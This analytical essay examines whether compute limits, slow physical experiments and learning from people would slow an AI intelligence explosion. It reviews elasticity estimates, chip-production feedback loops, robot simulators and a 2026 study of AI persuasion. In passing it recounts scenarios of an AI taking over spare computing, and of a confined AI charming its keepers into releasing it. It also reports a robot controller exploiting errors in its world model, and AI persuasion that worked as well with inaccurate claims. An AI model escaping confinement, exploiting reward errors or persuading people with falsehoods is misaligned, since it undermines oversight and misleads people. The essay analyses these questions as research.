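### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they measured how far the companies responded by using more research compute per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

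They also tried counting near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs, instead of compute, because a useful test of a new idea may have to grow as models do. Computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a smaller share of their research money on wages, which suggests that they couldn't easily use people in place of experiments. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

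The data are too poor to settle which is right. The headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest figures are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI is unsure what the reported spending categories mean, and it estimates that nine-tenths of development compute that year went to something other than final training runs.

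Both estimates depend only on changes over time, so an incorrect ratio would distort them only if it drifted. The version that counts experiments has a further problem because it uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, and the research compute figures are just training compute divided by three. Its close statistical fit is therefore weak evidence about substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

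The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks. It fell to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the original estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign labour and compute to research teams and measure the effect on progress. That would be expensive, so companies could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Whitfill co-wrote, also calls for experiments. Theoretical work has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the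 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human research labour but leaves out experimental compute, though it acknowledges that a shortage of compute could prevent a software explosion.

### Forethought's reply

Some critics of the software explosion borrow an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. With equal weights, that caps research output at about five times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Such studies often compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also count additional workers but not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms take time to reorganize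 around the input that has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks.

The point about reorganizing is partly circular, because working out how to do AI research with fewer experiments is itself research and may need experiments.

Forethought's better argument is that a company wants experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Labour and experiments would then both increase during a software explosion, even with a fixed number of chips.

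Critics can answer that only near-frontier experiments are useful. A better algorithm doesn't let a company run more of them, because the company also uses it to build a more capable frontier model. Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. That history is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, unless researchers also got much better at learning from small tests.

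There is some evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small tests. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting how one method improves with scale. Choosing between methods is harder, since the one that works best in a small model may not be the best in a large one. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, says his team found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is consistent with this. It puts the improvement in pretraining algorithms at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

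Forethought's best guess corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. By the table's figures, 1,000 times the labour would then produce between 10 and 32 times as much research. If progress kept pace with research output, a year's worth of progress at the recent rate would take between 11 days and five weeks. With the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the same progress would take at least ten weeks, however many researchers the company ran.

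This guess rests partly on a judgement, based on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, that a ceiling below ten times the current speed is implausible. That may be right, but people are bad at foreseeing the next obstacle once the present one is gone. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance that better software raises effective training compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

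### What the research yields

The elasticity determines how much research a company gets from its labour and chips. How much progress the research brings depends on the returns to it, which the discussion of retraining measured as r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
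| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is probably the closest to language models, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure comes from a crude comparison between algorithms for large problems, which typically became 28% more efficient each year, and programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, which grew by about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson themselves advise treating that figure with great caution.

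Eth and Davidson make upward adjustments like those of Davidson and Houlden and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips. They reach the lower range by judgement, but the formula above also halves r if the elasticity is 1 and the weights are equal.

The lower range still includes both progress that slows down and progress that speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes two months and the third four. At an r of 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the whole series would be over in about 102 days if no other limit intervened. This calculation ignores duplicated work, which would bring the two outcomes closer together.

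Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%. Even without an explosion, software could improve quickly for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the present pace of software and hardware combined. Davidson and Houlden, who also hold experimental compute constant, give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent rate would happen in less than one year.

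### Better chips and more factories

A company that can't run enough experiments can try to get more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI designs better algorithms, training data and tools. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

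| Loop | Main delay at present | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The percentages and gains are rough estimates by Davidson and colleagues that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to sustain themselves. If robots could do every job involved in making robots and factories, twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in their design would make growth accelerate. Hardware research has also had high returns. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of total research spending on graphics chips has halved the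 price of computing about five times. But much of the extra spending paid for more expensive experiments, so more AI labour alone might achieve less.

The hardware loops could therefore still drive an intelligence explosion if the software loop is weak, but it would start later. AI is also likely to automate chip research after software research, because specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person and many of the experiments are physical.

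A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the first batches add little to the chips already in use. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues infer that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A company could shorten the wait by buying a larger share of the new chips for its biggest training runs. Improvements to manufacturing take longer. If an AI devised a better way to print circuits, ASML would have to build the new machines and chipmakers would have to install them before they could make better chips.

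The stock of AI chips has grown faster than that 12-month doubling. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows by only about 5% in two weeks. If an AI could double the output of every chip factory overnight, the stock would grow by about 9% in two weeks.

Renting chips is much quicker than manufacturing them. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI in May 2026, so a leading company could in principle grow quickly by outbidding other users. SpaceX, for example, already rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes. If the data centre were already running, a large deal might bring an AI more chips within days of signing. But a company that used a tenth of the world's AI compute could increase its compute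 at most tenfold this way, and only once.

Speeding up chip production would take a lot of money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Capital spending on AI across the industry is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that the economy would have to change dramatically for chip production to accelerate much further.

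Chips also need memory and electricity, which take time to add. The fast memory in AI chips comes mainly from three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a better processor design doesn't produce more usable chips if their factories are full. At 1.4 kilowatts each, another million H100s would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor supplies. Running them would require new power stations, transmission lines and data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues list power as a possible limit on the growth of compute. An AI could design chips that use less energy per calculation, but it would still have to wait for them to be made.

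Davidson and colleagues think that advanced AI would shorten these delays, and that effective compute might eventually double every day or so. They compare chip production to fruit flies, which grow from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A population of flies can therefore double its number of brains within days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, so the comparison shows only that some kind of computer can grow that quickly. An industry would first have to invent machines that make useful chips at that speed, and build the first of them with today's factories.

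Davidson and colleagues call a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes time. They report that a standard model of the transition gives months, even with very aggressive assumptions. In the fastest of their three scenarios, a software explosion lasting months produces technology good enough to cut the hardware delays, so the hardware feedback loops are already fast when they begin. In another, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and further gains have to wait for chips and factories.

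## Experience that arrives at the pace of the physical world

A chemist wants to test 1,000 combinations of temperature and catalyst for a reaction that takes six hours. Testing them one at a time in a single reactor would take 250 days. With 1,000 reactors, the chemist could finish in six hours, but adding more reactors would not shorten that time.

More reactors, robots or copies of an AI let a learner gather more experience at once, but they don't shorten the time a single outcome takes to appear. An AI that practises on eight-hour tasks still has to wait eight hours for each result. These delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a chemist has to work in 20 successive six-hour rounds, the project takes at least five days.

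Engineers can sometimes shorten the delay itself. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a door hinge will last ten years. At 20 openings a day, that is 73,000 openings, and a machine that opens the hinge every five seconds can finish them in just over four days. But hinges also fail because metal rusts and grease dries out, and opening the door faster doesn't speed up either. The engineers can add heat and salt water, but they then need evidence that a month of this treatment matches years of ordinary weather, and the best evidence comes from hinges that have been through those years.

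Adding patients to a clinical trial can shorten it, up to a point. Suppose researchers need to see about 500 heart attacks to tell whether a drug prevents them, and 1% of patients have one each year. A trial with 10,000 patients takes five years, and a trial with 50,000 takes one. But the one-year trial would miss a side effect that appears only after three years of treatment. Researchers could get an answer within weeks by measuring blood pressure instead, but a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks.

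### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem just by thinking. In his blog post *Thinkism* (2008), he criticized a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and orders proteins from laboratories. Two days later, the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into the first piece of advanced nanotechnology. Kelly expected "not much" to happen on the day after the first smarter-than-human AI appeared.

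Kelly's main example was ageing. He argued that nobody could work out why cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take at least days and often years, and an AI can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. An AI could simulate a cell at high speed, but scientists would still have to check the simulation against slow experiments on real cells. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science, but not instantly.

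Protein folding has since turned out to suit computation better than his argument might suggest. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, where laboratories often needed months or years. But AlphaFold had to learn from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured over about five decades. An AI might make other discoveries quickly in the same way, wherever people have collected more data than they have managed to understand.

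### Better experiments

In their reply to Sandberg's list of limits, Loosemore and Goertzel considered slow experiments, using the example of an AI that needs a laboratory to develop faster hardware for itself. They suggested that the AI might get around delays that thought alone seems unable to shorten, such as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. It might devise tiny experiments that give the same information sooner, or find nanoscale versions of slow industrial processes. They admitted that nobody can tell in advance which experiments would allow this.

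Loosemore and Goertzel mainly argued that research laboratories are short of good scientists and are unlikely to have also reached the fastest possible experimental methods, so more scientists would probably find faster ones. They added that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about nature being too slow.

The argument shows that experiments could be faster, but not by how much. Both limits can also matter at once without any coincidence. A company normally stops hiring scientists when the same money would achieve more if spent on equipment, so a shortage of either can hold up its research. Some companies do complain about slow experiments. A drug's patent keeps running during trials, so a longer trial leaves the company less time to sell the drug without competition. Loosemore and Goertzel suggested that an AI a thousand times as capable as people might produce a thousand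 years of science in one year, but only if physical experiments didn't become a significant limit.

Yudkowsky now makes a similar allowance. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. By Amdahl's law, a car ten times as fast as the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky still expects greater intelligence to help a lot, because a cleverer experimenter can learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once.

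### How much an AI could infer from little data

Yudkowsky has also argued that people waste most of the evidence they already have. An ideal yes-or-no test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 such tests can pick out the right answer from a million. An experimenter whose tests each rule out only a quarter needs about 48. If each test takes six hours and depends on the result of the last, the ideal experimenter finishes in five days and the other in 12. If the ideal experimenter can plan all 20 tests in advance and run them together, they take six hours.

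Yudkowsky claimed in a short story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would seriously consider the theory, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He made the claim to show how far he thought people were from the ideal.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the video doesn't contain the evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam would show both apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous unseen mass lay below the picture, and an accelerating spaceship would be a simpler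 explanation. Frames of the same fall after the first few add almost no information.

To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Astronomers relied on centuries of observations of Mercury, and on photographs of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse, to choose general relativity over Newton's theory. titotal ends by revealing that the apple and grass pictures in the post were generated by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

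Titotal agrees that an AI could make discoveries much faster than people did from the same experiments, and that no real AI would be limited to two or three pictures. It would start with most of what scientists have published. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for questions where the decisive measurement already exists and nobody has noticed what it means. If no instrument has made the measurement, someone has to build one that can and wait for the result.

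### Practice in a simulator

Simulation can remove both limits if the simulator is accurate. The original AlphaGo studied 30 million moves by expert players and then practised for several months, according to Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played about five million games against itself in three days, or around 19 every second. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 570 years to play that many. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier, champion-defeating version by 100 games to 0.

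The program could fit so much play into so little time because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go. The rules are short, and programmers know them exactly. A computer can play thousands of games at once, and each ends far sooner than a game between people.

AlphaGo Zero became an important example in a dispute about whether intelligence can grow quickly. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, had argued in an essay that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing. He wrote that improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the factory. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

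*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts that any learner needs some experience but argues that it may not need a lot. For example, an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations, without seeing any of it. The reply finds no sharp line between Go and more general problems, and notes that human civilization also taught itself without outside help.

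The objection to Chollet's inference is sound, because needing experience doesn't mean that gathering it takes long. But AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence that an AI could gather it quickly. Humanity learned by experimenting in the real world, where nature determined the results. Programmers could give AlphaGo Zero the complete rules of Go, but nobody can write down the complete rules for how an octopus's arm moves through water.

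### When the simulator is wrong

Even a small error in a simulator can ruin what a robot learns, because training searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a robot can choose among many ways to grasp a cup, and the best one works 90% of the time with a real cup. The simulator is right about 99% of the grasps, but in it the other 1% always work, when in reality they always drop the cup. A robot that picked grasps at random would rarely use one of these, but a robot trained for the highest score will learn to use nothing else. It will then succeed every time in the simulator and fail every time with a real cup.

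Something similar has happened with real robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 review by Luo, Bai and colleagues, describes PlayWorld, a system in which a robot practises inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what its actions will do. With prolonged training, the reward in the world model kept rising while the physical robot succeeded less often, because the controller had adapted to small errors in the predictions. In another system, DexTouch-WM, when half of the training data was generated rather than real, the predictions were better but the controller scored lower.

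Developers can limit the damage by restricting practice to short stretches that begin in familiar situations, as a system called WISE does, or by giving less weight to predictions that look invented. But these precautions may keep a robot from ever practising the movements it needs next. Developers can instead update the world model with new physical trials, as VLAW does. VLAW did better than two alternatives with the same number of trials, though the experiment didn't isolate how much the updates contributed. Updating also requires waiting for real outcomes, a delay that simulation was supposed to remove.

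Transfer from simulation can still work well. In DrEureka, a language model writes programs that score a robot's behaviour, many simulated robots train on them in parallel, and the resulting controller runs a physical robot. Roboticists also vary friction, weight and other properties between simulated trials, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions that should include the real ones. MIRI's reply makes a similar suggestion, that an AI could practise on randomly generated bodies until it could quickly learn any of them. Varying the simulation helps with properties the designers thought to vary, but it can't teach the robot about an effect they left out, such as the way a rubber grip hardens in the cold.

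### What practice costs a robot

A program that fails a test can start again from a saved copy. A robot that drops a glass has to wait until someone sweeps up the pieces and fetches another. Luo and colleagues list several costs of this kind that software mostly avoids:

- After each attempt, a person or the robot itself must return the scene to a usable starting state. In one system, MEDAL++, the robot learned to do this alongside its main task and needed a person only occasionally.
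- Practice changes the equipment. Grippers wear down and sensors drift out of adjustment, so a lesson from last month may not fit the same robot today. Restoring an old version of the software doesn't repair a damaged gripper.
- Someone or something must judge each attempt. A sensor that detects whether an object has left the table is good enough while the robot mostly misses. Once the robot lifts reliably, the same sensor will also reward it for squeezing so hard that the object breaks.
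- A dangerous attempt can end the practice altogether. Safety limits prevent some accidents, but a new controller may behave in ways that the limits were not designed for.

Using more robots shortens the time needed to learn a task but increases the total robot-hours. In ENPIRE, AI coding agents run experiments on robots and rewrite the training software in response to the results. Going from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time to learn a block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the time to learn to insert a pin from more than 90 minutes to about 40. For block-pushing, the eight robots used about 16 robot-hours, over three times as many as the single robot. If Amdahl's law describes the block-pushing result, around a third of the original five hours can't be split among robots, and even an unlimited number of robots would need about an hour and a half. That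 estimate is only illustrative because it rests on two rough measurements.

A laboratory that trained a robot in a new skill every two hours could fit 84 rounds into a week, so robots don't always need months to improve. But pushing a block is a simple task with an immediate result. If a robot leaves a bolt loose while assembling an engine, the mistake might not be discovered for a year.

Good simulators, reset routines and libraries of skills save trials later, but they cost something to build. Luo and colleagues express the condition for such an investment to pay off as

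sum of (saving − upkeep) over all uses > cost of building

Suppose a world model takes 200 robot-hours to build, saves five hours on each new task and needs one hour of upkeep each time. It takes 50 tasks to recover the time spent building it. If the laboratory replaces the robot's hand after 30 tasks and the model no longer fits, 80 of those hours are never recovered. An AI that kept redesigning its own robots would face this problem constantly, because each new body would make some of its earlier experience out of date. Some experience does carry over. A method called ACCRUE reused small networks from earlier tasks, which cut the physical training time for later ones by 31% to 68.5%.

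The review found no physical experiment that isolates a gain from recursion, where a system uses what it has learned about improving itself to improve itself more effectively. This is partly because such experiments are slow. The system has to try many changes to its training method to learn which ones work, and judging each change takes at least one round of physical practice.

### Recording people at work

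An AI doesn't have to gather all its experience itself. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson estimates how long it would take to collect the experience needed for most jobs. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. After four months, the recordings would hold

1,000 people × 1/3 of a year = 333 years

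of work, which he rounds to 300. That is several times what any one person accumulates in a career. The whole project would be large, since 1,000 kinds of job would need a million people, but the number of people wouldn't add to the four months.

The estimate covers how much experience an AI can collect, but not how long outcomes take to appear. Although the recordings add up to 333 years, none follows anything for longer than four months. They might show 1,000 builders at every stage of a two-year project, but they couldn't show one of them making a decision about the foundations and discovering 18 months later that it was a mistake. They would show a farmer in only one season. Old plans, emails and accounts could fill in some of the missing history, though they often leave out the reasons for a decision.

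Watching a task also teaches less than doing it. Luo and colleagues explain that a robot which only copies demonstrations has trouble as soon as it makes a small mistake, because it is then in a situation that no demonstration covers and makes further mistakes. Roboticists deal with this by letting the robot act and having an expert correct it, which takes more time after the recording ends. Cameras also don't record the feel of a tight screw or the smell of an overheating motor.

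Davidson mentions two exceptions. If only one person does a particular job, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. And companies may refuse to share recordings that could help their competitors, although an AI company could offer a high price or promise to use the data only in a private version of the model. He still expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

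The estimate also assumes an AI that learns from as little data as a person does. Today's models would need much more than 300 years of experience for many jobs. Davidson expects a software explosion to produce an AI that learns as efficiently as a person before the recording starts, because a learning method that works on one kind of task usually works on others, even though a trained network often doesn't. The four months are therefore a delay between an AI that is very good at AI research and one that can do most other work, and don't slow the AI research itself.

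### How much of this AI research needs

None of Kelly's examples comes from AI research, which consists largely of programming and experiments on chips. Forethought notes that AI companies also have complete access to the setting where research skills matter, because the work happens on their own computers. If a model is bad at planning experiments, the company can study the failures directly, without collecting data from the physical world.

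MIRI's reply to Chollet describes a thought experiment in which AI researchers can think 1,000 times faster and have computers to work with, but can't carry out any new experiments in physics or biology. The reply estimates that AI progress would speed up perhaps 50-fold, rather than 1,000-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. At that rate, a year's progress would take about a week.

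The figure of 50 is a generous guess. By Amdahl's law, it means that only about 2% of the time in present-day AI research, or about seven days a year, is spent waiting for things that faster thought can't speed up. In the 180-day cycle described earlier, training alone took half the time. The fast researchers would have to get by with much smaller experiments, which the reply expects them to do. But the absence of new physics and biology would hardly hold them back, and Kelly gives no reason to think it would.

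Some AI research, such as work on better chips and robot controllers, needs physical experiments, but an AI can leave that work for later. The need for physical experiments is therefore a weak obstacle to rapid self-improvement in AI research, though a strong one to rapid progress in medicine, robotics or manufacturing.

Research inside a data centre can face a delay like that of a clinical trial. An AI can find out within hours whether a new algorithm helps a small model, much as a trial can show within weeks whether a drug lowers blood pressure. But small tests can mislead, and some flaws may appear only late in a full-scale run. With enough chips, the AI could test many algorithms at once, but it would still have to wait for a full-scale run to reach the point where the flaw appears.

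## Learning from people at the pace of people

Some writers think an AI could learn to understand people only by living among them. People take years to make friends, fall out and forgive each other, and a faster computer wouldn't speed that up. On this view, an AI would need something like a childhood before it could match an adult.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away. As a quicker way, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the program would be simple. As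 a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

A fast machine would not necessarily finish its education early. Turing pointed out that parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but a teacher can't talk faster to match. He also expected an experimenter to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. If each education took 15 years, testing four designs in a row would take 60 years, longer than writing the adult program by hand.

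How much a pupil can learn in a given time also depends on how the teacher communicates. Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the method, because each one conveys so little information. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and gets a blow for every wrong guess. If each word took ten guesses, a 250-word poem would take 2,500 guesses, though a teacher could read it aloud in two minutes. The machine would therefore also need a language. The case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, suggested to him that any channel could work for education if teacher and pupil could both communicate through it.

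### Whether a new AI would be a baby

In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang used the child machine to argue against a takeoff within seconds, hours or days. They thought the first artificial general intelligence would start out like a baby, with no experience, and could not acquire knowledge instantly. People who doubt that anyone could confine a superintelligence worry that it would charm its keepers into letting it out. Bieger and colleagues replied that a baby could not do this, and that its keepers would have a chance to step in if it began improving quickly. But they made a large exception for a system that could read and had internet access, which might acquire vast amounts of knowledge if its hardware and software were capable enough. They wanted developers to prevent that.

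AI companies did the opposite, and made reading the first thing a model does.

In *Machines that Dream* (2015), the neuroscientist Danko Nikolic argued that internet access would not be enough. He thought human intelligence depends on learning rules that evolution stored in our genes, and that these rules are too complicated for engineers to understand and write down. In his planned "AI-Kindergarten", human trainers would show machines how to behave in one situation after another, at every stage of their development. The machines would then find the learning rules through a long computation that he compared to dreaming. In *AI-Kindergarten* (2016), he concluded that intelligence "cannot bootstrap", any more than a machine can produce energy from nothing. A learner can't know in advance what it will learn from the world, so no algorithm could remove the time that learning takes.

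Like Chollet's argument about bodies and upbringing, this theory leaves open how long the learning takes. Nikolic expected his kindergarten to speed up the evolution of machines by a factor of millions. He also noted that schools pass on in a few years what civilization needed about 20,000 years to develop. The theory gives no reason why a faster pupil with a better teacher couldn't learn the same material in a few weeks.

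### What models learned from writing

Language models learn about people from a vast written record, including novels, interviews, advice columns and online arguments between strangers, rather than by growing up among them as infants do. A model that predicts the next line of a quarrel well must have learned something about how people respond to insults. The record has gaps, since people rarely write down a pause or a change in someone's tone of voice, but it covers far more interactions than anyone could witness in a lifetime.

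A company also has to collect this data only once. It can train a successor from scratch on the same text and any conversations it has stored, so the successor can learn from them in the time the training run takes.

Another problem with the baby argument is that if AI research requires an understanding of people, the first human-level AI has that understanding by definition. The years of upbringing might delay the arrival of such an AI, but they would not slow what it did in the following week.

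A forum post, *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off*, makes a version of the argument that partly avoids these objections. The writer accepts that models learned a lot from human writing, but points out that there is no historical record of how an AI should deal with people. Someone would have to produce that record. An AI can play several games of Go in a second, but it has to talk to people at their speed. The writer adds that each generation of AI has so far needed more data than the last.

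Much of the missing record now exists. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are public. Researchers often use WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that begins in April 2023.

### Many conversations at once

If a million people each talk to an AI during the same ten minutes, they produce about 19 years of dialogue. If 100 million people each did this once a week, they would produce about 1,900 years of dialogue a week. The slowness of human speech therefore hardly limits how fast an AI can learn skills that show their results within one conversation.

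The pace of people limits how fast an AI can learn when results take a long time to appear. A company might want an AI tutor that keeps teenagers interested in mathematics for a whole school year. It could try 1,000 teaching styles on a million pupils in September, but it would have to wait until June to find out which worked. If those results suggested a better style, the company would need another school year to test it. The forum post similarly argues that to learn to predict what an action leads to after a year, an AI has to see what happened a year after similar actions.

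Old records can replace some of this waiting, since schools have kept marks and reports for decades. But those records show how pupils responded to human teachers, and pupils may respond differently to an AI tutor that never gets tired and is available at any hour. Early signs, such as which pupils skip lessons in the second week, can also mislead, just as blood pressure can in a drug trial. An entertaining tutor can keep attendance high and still teach very little.

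### Persuasion without an upbringing

People might expect persuasion, a social skill, to require long experience with others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chat about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

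The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders relative to the neutral chat, and how far the AI models were ahead of each group.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
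| Elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The canvassers did about as well as amateurs with 13 practice conversations, so thousands of conversations with real people seem to add little to this skill. However, typed arguments about policy may be unlike most of the canvassers' work.

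In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's lead came largely from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This kind of persuasion is closer to knowing a lot of facts than to understanding a person. Still,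 an AI that can match coached champions under human limits has at least one expert-level social skill, which it acquired without a childhood.

It acquired the skill with some help from people. Its instructions were to provide information, because that strategy had been the most effective in earlier experiments with human participants. But such experiments take minutes per participant, and researchers can run thousands of them at the same time.

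The experiments also show that early results can mislead. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Judging the AI's lasting influence by the first result would have overestimated it nearly sevenfold, and running more conversations in parallel would not have revealed the mistake any sooner.

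All of the persuaders were strangers to the participants and communicated by typing. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech or face-to-face meetings, or compare the AI with someone the participant already knew and trusted. They do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, or whether experienced salespeople and negotiators would do better than debaters. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could win a colleague's confidence, though it is good evidence about persuasion in a fifteen-minute conversation with a stranger.

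### Simulated people

Go programs avoided the slowness of human opponents by playing against themselves. A company could try something similar by having one model play a human user while another practises talking to it.

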